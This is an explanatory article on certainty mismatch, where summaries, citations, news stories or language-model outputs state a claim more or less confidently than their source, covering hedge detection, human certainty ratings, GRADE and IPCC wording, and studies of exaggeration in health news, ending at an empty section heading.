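# Certainty mismatch between sources and generated claims: dropped hedges and added confidence

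## What it means for a claim to be more certain than its source

A certainty mismatch occurs when a claim sounds more or less certain than its source does about the same statement. It can arise in any restatement, such as when a journalist reports a study, a scientist cites a colleague, or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) summarises a document. The restatement is on the same topic and its citation is genuine, but it omits a "may" or adds a "clearly".

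Take a constructed example. A medical paper contains this passage:

> In this small trial the drug may have reduced relapses.

Later texts cite the passage for three different claims:

- "The drug may reduce relapses."
- "The drug reduces relapses."
- "The drug might conceivably reduce relapses."

The claim with "may" is as certain as the passage, the claim with "reduces" is more certain, and the claim with "might conceivably" is less certain. In all three cases, the citation leads to a real paper on the right drug and outcome, so checking that the source exists and fits the topic would not catch either mismatch.

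### The vocabulary

*Expressed certainty* is how certain a text's wording makes a statement sound to a reader. It is a property of the text and can differ from the author's own certainty. For example, a researcher who is convinced that a drug works can still write that it "may" work.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a statement, like "may" in the passage. A *booster* strengthens commitment, like "clearly" in "The drug clearly reduces relapses". In *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, a standard reference on both, the linguist Hyland traces differences in how disciplines use them to the conventions of the communities that researchers write for. If he is right, "may" could signal different amounts of doubt in a philosophy journal and a chemistry journal.

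*Epistemic modality* marks a statement as possible, probable or necessary given what is known. In "The relapses have stopped, so the drug must be working", the word "must" marks a conclusion drawn from evidence. Epistemic modality overlaps with hedging but also includes words like "must", which are hardly weak.

Evidential markers and non-factive verbs also affect how certain a claim sounds when one text restates another. An *evidential marker*, such as "according to the trial report", shows where a statement comes from. A *non-factive verb*, such as "suggest", introduces a statement without committing the writer to its truth. "The data suggest that the drug reduces relapses" can be correct even if the drug is useless, but "The team discovered that the drug reduces relapses" cannot. Replacing "suggest" with "discovered" therefore raises certainty, even though neither sentence contains a modal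 verb. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) include hedges, non-factive verbs and source attributions among the markers that authors use to distinguish established claims from tentative ones.

Many sentences carry no marker of certainty, and readers seem to take them as confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on emphatic openings ("I'm certain it's") nearly 90% of the time and looked the answer up about 90% of the time after hedged ones. They relied on openings with no marker about as often as on emphatic ones. The group was small and the task artificial, but the result fits ordinary experience of reading. A writer can therefore inflate the drug claim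 by deleting "may", without adding a booster.

### Mismatch as a relation between two texts

Belem and colleagues give the idea a simple form. Let *c* be a function that assigns each text a degree of expressed certainty between 0 and 1. The certainty difference between a source and its restatement is then

δ = *c*(restatement) − *c*(source).

When δ is zero, the restatement has preserved the certainty of the source. A positive δ is *inflation* and a negative δ is *deflation*. If a reader placed the trial passage at 0.5 and "The drug reduces relapses" at 0.9, the difference would be 0.4, a clear inflation. (The numbers here are invented; researchers have built rating scales and trained models to supply real ones.)

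A sentence can therefore be judged inflated only by comparing it with its source. "The drug reduces relapses" is a faithful restatement of a source that reads "Across forty trials the drug consistently reduced relapses". *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) makes the same point about scientific prose generally: confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated.

The two texts must also concern the same statement. If someone cites the trial passage for "The drug lowers blood pressure", the passage has nothing to do with blood pressure, so there is no point in comparing how certain the two texts are. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects claims with real but insufficient citations, including a case of certainty mismatch. The cited passage said that men *may have been* more susceptible to a historical plague, but the answer citing it said that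 they *were*. The paper calls this "citation laundering", where a related source makes an over-strong claim look warranted.

Deflation, or understating a source's certainty, gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like modesty, but it also misreports the source. For example, if forty trials support a result and the source treats it as settled, a writer who says it "might conceivably" be true wrongly tells the reader that the question is open.

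### Truth, calibration and scope

A claim can be true and still be more certain than its source. Suppose a passage about a small trial says that a drug may reduce relapses, and a writer cites it for the claim "The drug reduces relapses." If a large and careful trial later confirms that the drug works, the claim was true when the writer made it, but it still went beyond the passage. Likewise, "The drug may reduce relapses" would restate the passage faithfully even if the trial data turned out to be worthless. Wang and colleagues applied this distinction in their instructions to annotators, who had to ignore whether a claim was true and consider only what wording the displayed citation supported.

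A claim that is more certain than its source can mislead readers even when it is true. A reader with no access to the later trial takes the citation as the reason to believe the claim, and concludes that one small trial settled the question. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) uses three helpful terms from Hyland. *Linguistic certainty* is the strength with which a publication makes a claim, *epistemic certainty* is the extent to which evidence supports it, and *social certainty* is the extent to which other researchers accept it. A mismatch is a difference in linguistic certainty between two texts, so changes in the evidence for the drug or in its reputation among doctors don't affect it.

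People also often confuse mismatch with calibration, especially when the writer is a language model. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 95% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 95% are true. A well-calibrated model that has processed the whole literature on the drug might give "the drug works" a probability of 95%. If a user asks it to summarise the trial passage and it writes "The drug reduces relapses", it misreports the passage, even though the sentence is defensible as an expression of the model's own estimate.

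A model can have poor *linguistic calibration*, the agreement between its accuracy and the confidence its wording conveys, without any certainty mismatch. Zhou and colleagues also prompted nine language models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence in words. Only 53% of the answers containing expressions of certainty were correct. This is poor calibration, but not a certainty mismatch, because the models were not restating a source passage.

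Changes of scope are harder to distinguish from changes of certainty. Suppose a source reports that some adults relapsed less often on the drug, and a claim citing it reads "People relapse less often on the drug". The claim now covers everyone, although no hedge has been dropped. Linguists call such sentences *generics*, which are present-tense generalisations about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "many". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" with "some people benefit from a Mediterranean diet".

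Their experiment offers some evidence that readers, like linguists, distinguish scope from certainty. They presented 18 research conclusions as bare generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"), and collected ratings on five-point scales from 432 people, along with 100 sets of responses from two chatbots. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely the finding applied, but 0.05 points higher on credibility. Hedged versions scored lower than generics on both, by 0.30 and 0.14 points. So writers can narrow a claim without making it less believable, although the separation is not perfect, since hedges also narrowed the perceived scope. The drug example shows how easy it is to miss a change in scope. "The drug may reduce relapses" keeps the certainty of its source but widens the scope, because the passage is in the past tense and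 about one trial, while the claim is in the present tense and about the drug in general.

Wang and colleagues describe an answer stating that exposure to a drug causes an adverse event, although the cited source reports only an observational association and notes that causality could not be established. Causation is a stronger claim than association, and an author can be sure or unsure about either. Changing "Exposure is clearly associated with the event" to "Exposure may cause the event" lowers the expressed certainty but still goes beyond the evidence. This is a good reason to treat certainty as only one of several dimensions of claim strength.

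### Hard cases

A summary's certainty is better judged as a whole than sentence by sentence, because a caveat in one sentence can qualify a claim in another. A summary might read, "The drug reduces relapses. The trial was small, and its authors regard the result as tentative." The first sentence alone is more certain than the source passage, but the summary as a whole is about right. The source should also be read as a whole. Wang and colleagues take a passage's stated limitations into account when judging what it warrants.

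A paper can state the same result with more certainty in one section than in another, which makes a mismatch harder to judge. Thelwall had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, grade how strongly articles in eight journals asserted their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion received the lowest average grade in six of the journals. He did not compare the grades with human judgments, because he was interested in how a model would read the text, and all eight journals came from one publisher. If the pattern is real, a writer can match the certainty of an abstract exactly and still sound more certain than the discussion in the same paper. Whether there is a mismatch then depends on which passage counts as the source, so an assessor has to name the passage as well as the paper.

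**Missing attribution.** Changing "According to the manufacturer, the drug reduces relapses" to "The drug reduces relapses" is inflation, because the second writer takes responsibility for a claim that the first left to the manufacturer. But the effect of deleting an attribution depends on whether it distanced the writer from the claim or supported it. Peters and colleagues point to earlier experiments by DeJesus and colleagues in which undergraduates often judged findings introduced by "demonstrates" or "shows" to be at least as conclusive as the bare statement. Removing "The trial demonstrates that" might therefore leave the expressed certainty unchanged or even lower it.

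"May" can give permission instead of expressing doubt, as in "Patients may take the drug with food." If a leaflet restates this as "Patients are allowed to take the drug with food", a program that counts hedge words will report a lost hedge even though the certainty hasn't changed. A rough test is to replace "may" with "it is possible that". "It is possible that the drug reduced relapses" keeps the meaning of the trial passage, while "It is possible that patients take the drug with food" turns a permission into a guess. "Doctors may stop the drug after a year" could be a rule or a forecast, and only the surrounding text can show which.

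*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) gives the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses strong doubt without using any word from the paper's list of hedges. Across the scientific findings that annotators rated, the correlation between the number of hedges and overall certainty had a magnitude of only 0.55, which leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Expressed certainty should therefore be defined by a reader's judgment of the wording rather than by a count of particular words. A summariser who drops the "further research" sentence and copies everything else inflates the claim without deleting a hedge word. The summary "The drug may reduce relapses" also loses a reason for doubt by omitting that the trial was small, but this is a slight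 loss compared with dropping "may".

A claim can be more certain than its cited source and still be well supported by other evidence. Suppose an analysis of forty trials has established that a drug works, but a writer who knows this cites only one small trial for "The drug reduces relapses". The sensible way to fix this mismatch is to change the citation and keep the sentence. When a sentence cites several papers together, comparing it with each one separately can mislead, since three tentative trials that agree may justify more confidence than is stated in any one of them. Wang and colleagues left combinations of sources out of their test because assessing them requires a judgment about the whole set.

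### What the wording does to readers

Dropping a hedge matters because it can change how far readers believe a claim. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 304 American adults rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a factual claim was to be true or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI-generated response. The experimenters varied the tone of the response but kept its content and level of detail the same. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Plain responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses showed no such effect.

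Plain wording thus moved people the most, and deleting the "may" from "The drug may reduce relapses" produces plain wording. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so the extra movement took people towards the truth. If the source itself were tentative, nothing in it would justify that extra movement. The citation may not make readers more cautious either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, from earlier experimental work, that citations can increase trust even when they provide weak support.

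## Measuring how certain a sentence sounds

Researchers need a certainty score for both a source and its restatement before they can subtract the first from the second. There are three ways to score a sentence: search it for words that usually signal doubt, ask people to rate how certain it sounds, or train a model to predict their ratings.

### Hedge words and what they cover

The simplest tool is a list of hedging words and phrases. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) lists ten in its appendix, including "might", "unclear", "possibly", "could be" and "hard to say". A language model decides whether a medical paper belongs in a review, and the system prompts it to reconsider if its answer contains any of them. That may be enough to catch a hesitant answer, but the list would work badly on research claims. It lacks "may", "probably" and "suggests",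 so it would not distinguish "The drug may reduce relapses" from "The drug reduces relapses".

A longer list creates the opposite problem, because many words that signal doubt also have other uses. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) measured how often this happens. Two linguists marked every *cue*, a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty or negation, in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. A third linguist settled their disagreements. "Or" expressed uncertainty in 98% of its appearances in the radiology reports, as in "viral or reactive airways disease", but in 9% of its appearances in the abstracts. "Appear" is a cue in "The drug appears to work" but not in a sentence about when larvae appear. "Cannot" normally signals negation, but it helps to express doubt in "A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded".

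Modal verbs are also hard to classify, since "may" can give permission and "must" can express an obligation. Danilava and Schommer (2018), in *A Semi-Automatic Framework to Discover Epistemic Modalities in Scientific Articles*, tried to separate these uses from epistemic ones by rule. Their rule treats "must" as marking a conclusion when certain verb forms follow it, as in "must have been", and an obligation otherwise. It misclassifies their own example of a conclusion, "he must be in school", as an obligation because the sentence contains none of the listed forms. Their rules also treat "may" as epistemic everywhere, even when it gives permission.

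A sentence can hedge one claim and state another with certainty, so a detector needs to find the scope of each cue as well as the cue itself. The *scope* is the part of the sentence that the cue makes uncertain. One BioScope sentence reads, "These findings that may be from an acute pneumonia include minimal bronchiectasis as well." (Bronchiectasis is a widening of the airways.) The scope of "may" ends at "pneumonia". A summary that says "The patient has minimal bronchiectasis" is therefore as certain as the source, but one that says "The findings are from an acute pneumonia" inflates the certainty. A detector that labels whole sentences cannot distinguish between these two summaries.

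Vincze and colleagues had their linguists mark the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope. Grammar determines the scope in most cases. A verb's scope usually runs from the verb to the end of its clause. "Possible" before a noun covers only the noun phrase, but after "is" it covers the whole sentence. "Seems" also covers its subject, because "The treatment seems to be successful" means the same as "It seems that the treatment is successful". When two cues are side by side, the linguists mark each one separately. The phrase "may indicate early reactive airways disease" therefore contains two cues, though few readers would find it twice as doubtful as "may be early reactive airways disease".

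*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built systems to find uncertain sentences, defined as sentences with at least one cue, or to find cues together with their scopes. The organisers scored the systems by F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the system flags) and has a maximum of 100. The best system scored 86.4 on sentences from biology papers. The best score for scope was 57.3, under a rule that counted an entry only if it matched the cue and both ends of the scope exactly. When Vincze and colleagues compared their two linguists on the scopes of uncertainty cues in full papers, the agreement by F-score was 62.5. The comparison is loose because the articles were different, but much of the systems' shortfall may be due to the difficulty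 of the task.

On Wikipedia text, where the best score was 60.2, the organisers were looking for *weasel words* instead. Wikipedia's editors use this term for wording that gives an opinion without a source or is too vague to check, such as "some people claim". Farkas and colleagues also count "clearly" and "obviously" as weasel words. By that standard, "The drug clearly reduces relapses" is an uncertain sentence, although it sounds at least as sure as the version without "clearly". A detector trained on such data would be bad at finding inflation, because it puts hedges and boosters in one class.

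Even a perfect hedge detector would only show whether a sentence expresses doubt. It would miss a change from "The drug may reduce relapses" to "The drug probably reduces relapses", because both sentences express doubt, although the second is more certain.

### Asking readers

Pei and Jurgens had annotators rate how certain findings from scientific abstracts and news articles sounded, using a six-point scale. They recruited the annotators from an American university, and the annotators had long experience of reading science and science news. After an hour of training, Pei and Jurgens kept those whose ratings agreed well with a reference set and gave them four more rounds of practice and discussion.

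The annotators looked at six aspects of each finding in a separate round, so that the details would not influence the overall impression. For each aspect, they decided whether it was present and, if so, whether the wording was certain or uncertain.

| Aspect | What the certainty concerns | Example of uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A specific quantity | "approximately 250 individuals participated in this study" |
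| Extent | A proportion, or the size of a change | "a moderate increase of suicide in Winter" |
| Probability | Whether something happens or is linked to something else | "This medicine could possibly cure cancer" |
| Framing | How the scientist or journalist presents the finding | "We suspect A has effects on B" |
| Condition | A circumstance on which the finding depends | "Cancer could be cured if the medicine can be made shelf-stable" |
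| Suggestion | An implication or a future action | "Patients probably need more medicine to cure this disease" |

A sentence can be certain in one aspect and uncertain in another. For "Arctic sea ice is declining at a rate of nearly 13 percent per decade", the annotators marked number and extent as uncertain because of "nearly", but probability as certain, since the sentence leaves no doubt that the ice is declining. Across the dataset, overall ratings were much lower for sentences with doubt about probability or suggestion, but only slightly lower for those with doubt about number or extent. Changing "nearly 13 percent" to "13 percent" would therefore barely affect the overall rating. The rating could also stay the same if a writer removed a doubt about probability and added a vague number.

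The annotation ran in three phases. A random sample of scientific text would have consisted mostly of confident sentences (in one earlier corpus, 87% of the labelled data was very certain), so for the first phase Pei and Jurgens chose 1,000 findings by how many hedges from Hyland's list they contained. Half had none, 35% had one and 15% had two or more. At least two people rated each of these findings overall, and three judged its aspects. The second phase added 400 findings on which an early model had low confidence and 600 chosen to contain the rarer aspects. The third added 200 random findings to represent ordinary text. Removing the items that turned out not to be findings left 2,167.

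Two features of this design limit what the ratings can show. The totals imply that in the second and third phases each finding received one overall rating, one set of aspect judgments, or one of each, so ratings could not be averaged across annotators. Pei and Jurgens also located findings in the news by searching for phrases like "found that" and "suggests that", then kept only the words that followed. "I conclude that we live in one of infinitely many universes" became "We live in one of infinitely many universes", which sounds much more certain. Because the annotators never saw the introductory verbs, the ratings for the news half of the data cannot reflect the difference between "discovered" and "suggests".

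### A doubtful sentence without a hedge

Hedge counts have a correlation of only 0.55 with the overall ratings, so they account for about 30% of the variation (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Two sentences illustrate how counts and ratings can differ. One, about liquid-repellent surfaces, contains four words from the list and was rated 4.0. But three of those words don't express doubt, since two are "apparent" in the technical term "apparent receding contact angle" and one is "rather" in "rather than". The other says that jet lag "might be linked" with cancer, and it was rated 1.0 with only one hedge.

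The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" received a 1.5, although it contains no hedges. "Whether" introduces an open question, and the call for further research implies that nobody has answered it. In their aspect labels, Pei and Jurgens mark a very similar sentence, which begins "More research is needed", as uncertain about probability and certain about suggestion. The writer is sure about what scientists should do but unsure about what is true. A program that equates certainty with the absence of hedges would rate such a sentence at the top of the scale.

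Adding "whether" to the list would catch this sentence. Farkas and colleagues give an example in which the text marked as uncertain begins at "whether". But the longer list would also flag "We tested whether the drug reduces relapses, and it does", which expresses no doubt. Both lists fail because they check only which words are present, and certainty depends on how the words fit together.

### Predicting the ratings

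Because people cannot rate hundreds of thousands of sentences, Pei and Jurgens trained models to predict their annotators' ratings. They evaluated the models by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation.

| Model | Full test set | Random findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on hedge words | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Regression on all words and short phrases | 0.55 | 0.44 |
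| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

A regression on hedge words gives each hedge a weight and adds up the weights for a sentence. It scored about zero, even though hedge counts had a correlation of 0.55 with ratings in the first phase. Pei and Jurgens attribute the low score to the small share of findings in the random sample that contain a hedge. The regression predicts the same rating for every sentence without a hedge, while readers rate those sentences differently. In the first phase, half of the findings contained hedges by design, which made hedge counts look more informative than they would be in ordinary text.

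The regression on all words did much better, so words outside the hedge list must carry much of the information about certainty. RoBERTa and SciBERT are neural language models that can use word order and context, and SciBERT was trained on scientific articles. The small difference between their scores was not statistically significant, so most of the gain did not depend on training on scientific text. Scores also varied between runs, and the best of five SciBERT runs reached 0.70. For the six aspects, SciBERT achieved an average F-score of 0.66 (out of 1). It was weak on uncertain conditions because annotators had marked fewer than 10% of conditions as uncertain, which left few examples to learn from.

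Squaring 0.63 gives about 0.40, so SciBERT's predictions account for roughly 40% of the variation in ratings. That is a real improvement on counting hedges but still a shaky basis for judging one sentence. Averages over many sentences are more reliable because random errors cancel out. Pei and Jurgens applied the best run to 431,000 findings and found slightly lower certainty in news than in abstracts. Averaging does not correct systematic errors, such as those from removing "suggests that".

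### Why readers disagree

The quality of the ratings limits any model trained on them. Pei and Jurgens measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if people had assigned ratings by chance. α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.67 for overall certainty and averaged 0.57 for the six aspects. Pei and Jurgens compare this with a 2007 study by Rubin, in which annotators rated the certainty of news on five levels and reached 0.41 on a related measure, Cohen's κ. They warn that the two measures are not directly comparable, but training the annotators seems to have helped.

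Readers disagree partly because they interpret words differently. One takes "probably" as nearly sure and another as slightly better than even, and reading more carefully won't reconcile them. Other sentences give mixed signals, like the call for further research, where one reader might give more weight to the firm recommendation than another does. Readers can also disagree about which words a modifier applies to. In "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected", "mild" could apply to both diseases or only to the viral one, and Vincze and colleagues found that context usually doesn't settle such cases. In abstracts, their two linguists agreed less on uncertainty cues (F-score 79) than on negation cues (91). Experience mattered too, as the linguist with more practice in analysing scientific texts matched the expert's final version much more closely than her colleague did.

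A little algebra shows what this does to a model's score. Suppose that each rating *x* is the sum of a sentence's true score *t* and a random error *e* that is unrelated to it. The reliability of the ratings, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true scores:

ρ = var(*t*) / var(*x*).

A model that predicted every true score exactly would correlate with single ratings at √ρ, because it could not predict the errors in those ratings. If we take 0.67 as an estimate of ρ, this ceiling is √0.67 ≈ 0.82, and SciBERT's 0.63 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.77 with the true scores (0.63 / 0.82). If the reliability were 0.41, the ceiling would be 0.64, and even a perfect model would score about the same as SciBERT.

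These figures are rough and probably too optimistic. The 0.67 comes from the first phase, for which Pei and Jurgens chose an unusually wide range of hedged and unhedged sentences. In ordinary text most findings sound fairly certain, so the true scores vary less, and reliability drops unless the errors shrink too. The test set consists mostly of random findings with a single rating each. By the standard formula for averages, five ratings per sentence, each with a reliability of 0.67, would have a combined reliability of 0.91. With only one rating per sentence, error is a particular problem for anyone who subtracts one score from another, because the difference contains the errors of both.

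The algebra assumes that each sentence has a true score, but it may not have one. If half of all readers place "may" at 2 and the other half at 4, the average of 3 matches no reader's judgment. Pei and Jurgens screened and trained their annotators, which raised agreement by producing a group who read alike. Their scores therefore describe how certain a sentence sounds to practised readers of science, and the public may read it differently. Anyone who reports a certainty score should say whose reading it represents.

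### Newer schemes and detectors

Researchers still use hand-written rules to detect uncertainty. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) presents UnScientify, a program that matches sentences against as many as 89 patterns in twelve groups, such as predictions and conditional statements. Unlike a plain word list, the patterns take grammar into account. After a match, the program checks for wording that cancels the doubt, as in "no evidence to support this hypothesis". It then determines whether the uncertainty is the writer's own or comes from a cited study. This step matters for mismatch because a writer can report someone else's doubt without sharing it.

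UnScientify correctly labelled 80.8% of 975 test sentences from journals in medicine, biology, social science and other fields. Human annotators had labelled 434 of the sentences as uncertain. The best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, scored 79.9%, and GPT-4, which received instructions but no training on the task, scored 73.8% at best. UnScientify's lead over RoBERTa is about nine sentences, too few to show that rules work better than trained models. The generative models in the test (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

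UnScientify caught 96% of the uncertain sentences but also flagged about 168 that the annotators had not labelled uncertain. It missed "The study needs to be replicated in different settings using a larger sample size", which closely resembles the hedge-free sentence from Pei and Jurgens. It also missed a sentence stating that only a subset of people who drink develop colorectal cancer. Ningrum and colleagues count this as uncertain because their definition includes a lack of precision. Under the definition of expressed certainty used here, it is a confident statement about some drinkers, and its vagueness concerns scope. The sample also favours methods based on cues, since Ningrum and colleagues found 880 of the 975 sentences by searching for known cue words.

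GPT-4 was also inconsistent. With its best-scoring settings, it changed its label for 98 of the 975 sentences at least once in three identical runs. Reducing the randomness of its output halved this to 49. If an assessor used such a model to compare a source with its restatement, the model would sometimes label identical sentences differently. Taking the majority label from three runs, as Ningrum and colleagues did, reduces the problem but triples the computation.

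A language model can also extract the hedges and leave the scoring to another step. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract any hedge phrase in a form that would fit a sentence on any topic, so "Emmett is a possibility" yields "is a possibility". With this method, nobody has to list every hedge in advance. But the prompt's examples range from "almost certain" to "unlikely", so each extracted phrase must still be assigned a level of certainty before anyone can tell whether a restatement is stronger.

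*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes genuine epistemic markers, which tie a claim to evidence or limit it, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds cautious but does neither. In "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory", both "some studies suggest" and "may" are genuine. A remark like "These are deep and difficult questions" (an invented example) would be performed, since it leaves the claims around it as strong as before. The distinction is useful because a summariser could replace a genuine hedge with a performed one without changing the hedge count.

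Bakhshi applied the scheme to 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and recent language models. Performed hesitancy appeared about twice as often per sentence in the models' texts as in the human ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because his prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", and the human writers had no such instruction. The prompt may have produced some of the hesitancy he counted.

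### Words with a prescribed level

Raters disagree about "probably" partly because nobody has given them a definition, but a few fields do define such words. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers choose a level by considering whether the studies are biased, whether they contradict one another, whether they address the question directly, how precise their results are, and whether unpublished studies might change the conclusion. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, gives the wording for each level.

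The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" and related terms to mean fixed ranges of probability.

| Wording | Scheme | Prescribed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug reduces relapses" | GRADE | High certainty |
| "The drug probably reduces relapses" | GRADE | Moderate certainty |
| "The drug may reduce relapses" | GRADE | Low certainty |
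| "The effects of the drug on relapses are very uncertain" | GRADE | Very low certainty |
| "Very likely" | IPCC | Probability of 90–100% |
| "Likely" | IPCC | Probability of 66–100% |
| "About as likely as not" | IPCC | Probability of 33–66% |
| "Unlikely" | IPCC | Probability of 0–33% |

With a scheme like this, two texts can be compared by looking up their words. If a review says that a drug "probably reduces" relapses, a summary that says "reduces" inflates the certainty by one level, and one that says "may reduce" deflates it by one level. A sentence with no hedge belongs at the top level, which matches how readers tend to interpret such sentences.

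GRADE-based wording also separates certainty from effect size. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces a table of suggested statements from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes medical reviews. For a small effect, the table gives "reduces slightly" at high certainty and "probably reduces slightly" at moderate certainty. A journalist who drops "probably" from the second statement overstates its certainty, while dropping "slightly" overstates the effect. The IPCC separates the probability of an outcome from its authors' confidence in a finding. They rate confidence from "very low" to "very high" based on the evidence and how far it agrees, so "high confidence" is not a probability.

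Prescribed wording helps only where writers follow the scheme. The cannabis overview uses GRADE wording where the underlying reviews had graded their evidence, and reports only the statistical difference where they had not. Readers therefore need to know whether a result was graded before they take a missing "probably" as a sign of high certainty. The same word can also have different meanings in different schemes. In Cochrane's table, "likely" is interchangeable with "probably" and indicates moderate certainty, with no number attached, while in an IPCC report it means a probability of at least 66%. A news article that copies "likely" from either source usually omits the definition, so its readers rely on their own understanding of the word.

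## How certainty changes when research is reported in the news

The usual complaint about science journalism is that reporters remove doubt, for example by writing that a drug helps when the scientist wrote that it "may" help. Pei and Jurgens cite Weiss and Singer (1988) and Fahnestock (2009) in support. Much of the numerical evidence comes from studies of British health news, but those studies mostly measured something other than certainty.

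### Exaggeration in British health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases about health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the matching journal articles and 668 news stories. Coders compared the press releases and news stories with the journal articles, looking for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from observational data, and results from animals, cells or simulations presented as if they applied to people. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, used the same method on 534 press releases from eight journals, including *Nature* and the *Lancet*, and on 582 news stories.

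| Exaggeration | Issuer of the release | Press releases | All news stories | News after an exaggerated release | News after any other release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Universities | 40% | 36% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim | Universities | 33% | 39% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | Universities | 36% | 47% | 86% | 10% |
| Advice | Journals | 23% | 27% | 46% | 25% |
| Causal claim | Journals | 21% | 38% | 80% | 26% |

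Many of the exaggerations in the news were already in the press release. The published counts imply that, of the news stories that overstated a causal claim, about 70% in the university data and about 55% in the journal data followed a press release that did the same. A boldly worded article could mislead both press officers and journalists, so these figures don't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. A randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, gives more direct evidence that press releases influence the news, though the effect was small. When the researchers suggested wording for press release headlines that matched the strength of the evidence, 56% of news headlines also matched the evidence, compared with 52% without such suggestions. The main claims in the stories showed no significant difference.

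Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the university study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. They again found that news stories overstated causal claims far more often when the press release had done so (82%) than when it had not (16%). They did not find the same pattern for advice, which stories exaggerated slightly less often after an exaggerated press release (49%) than after any other (60%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains this result. Under that definition, a journalist who covers a study on the benefits of chocolate and warns readers not to eat too much counts as exaggerating if the journal article contains no such warning.

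### Why these rates are not rates of certainty mismatch

Advice is a recommendation, and a writer can make one without claiming to be any surer of the finding. Applying a mouse result to people changes the scope of the claim. The causal scale comes closest to certainty. It has seven levels, and the lowest two are for texts that mention no relation or deny one. For a study of wine and cancer, the other five run upwards as follows:

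- "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates"
- "drinking wine linked to cancer risk"
- "drinking wine might increase cancer risk"
- "drinking wine can increase cancer risk"
- "drinking wine increases cancer risk"

A journalist who changes "might increase" to "increases" drops a hedge, which is inflation in the sense used here. Changing "is associated with" to "might increase" adds a hedge while replacing an association with a cause. The scale treats both changes as exaggeration, so readers cannot tell from a rate of 39% how many stories dropped a hedge.

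Readers may not notice some changes in certainty. Bratton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Adams and colleagues in which readers did not consistently distinguish between "might", "linked" and "associated". When Adams and colleagues recoded the 2011 data and stopped counting changes between these wordings, the exaggeration rates fell, although the link between press releases and news remained strong.

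The measured rates also depend on which passages are compared. Sumner and colleagues compared the title and first two sentences of each story with the strongest statement anywhere in the article's abstract or discussion. If an article says "increases" once and "may increase" everywhere else, a headline with "increases" counts as accurate. If the article never goes beyond "may increase", a story that opens with "increases" counts as an exaggeration, even if it explains the doubts further down and conveys about the right certainty as a whole. The coders counted only exaggeration, so the rates don't show whether understatement was just as common.

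Caveats reflect expressed certainty more directly than any of the three kinds of exaggeration. One story, for example, noted that a population study "cannot say definitively" that sugary drinks raise blood pressure. In the combined university and journal data, Sumner and colleagues found caveats about causal claims in 14% of the relevant press releases and 18% of the news stories. Journalists included a caveat in 46% of stories whose press release had one and in 10% of those whose press release had none. The coders did not look for caveats in the journal articles, so it remains unknown how many of the articles' caveats were lost.

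### Comparing news findings with abstracts

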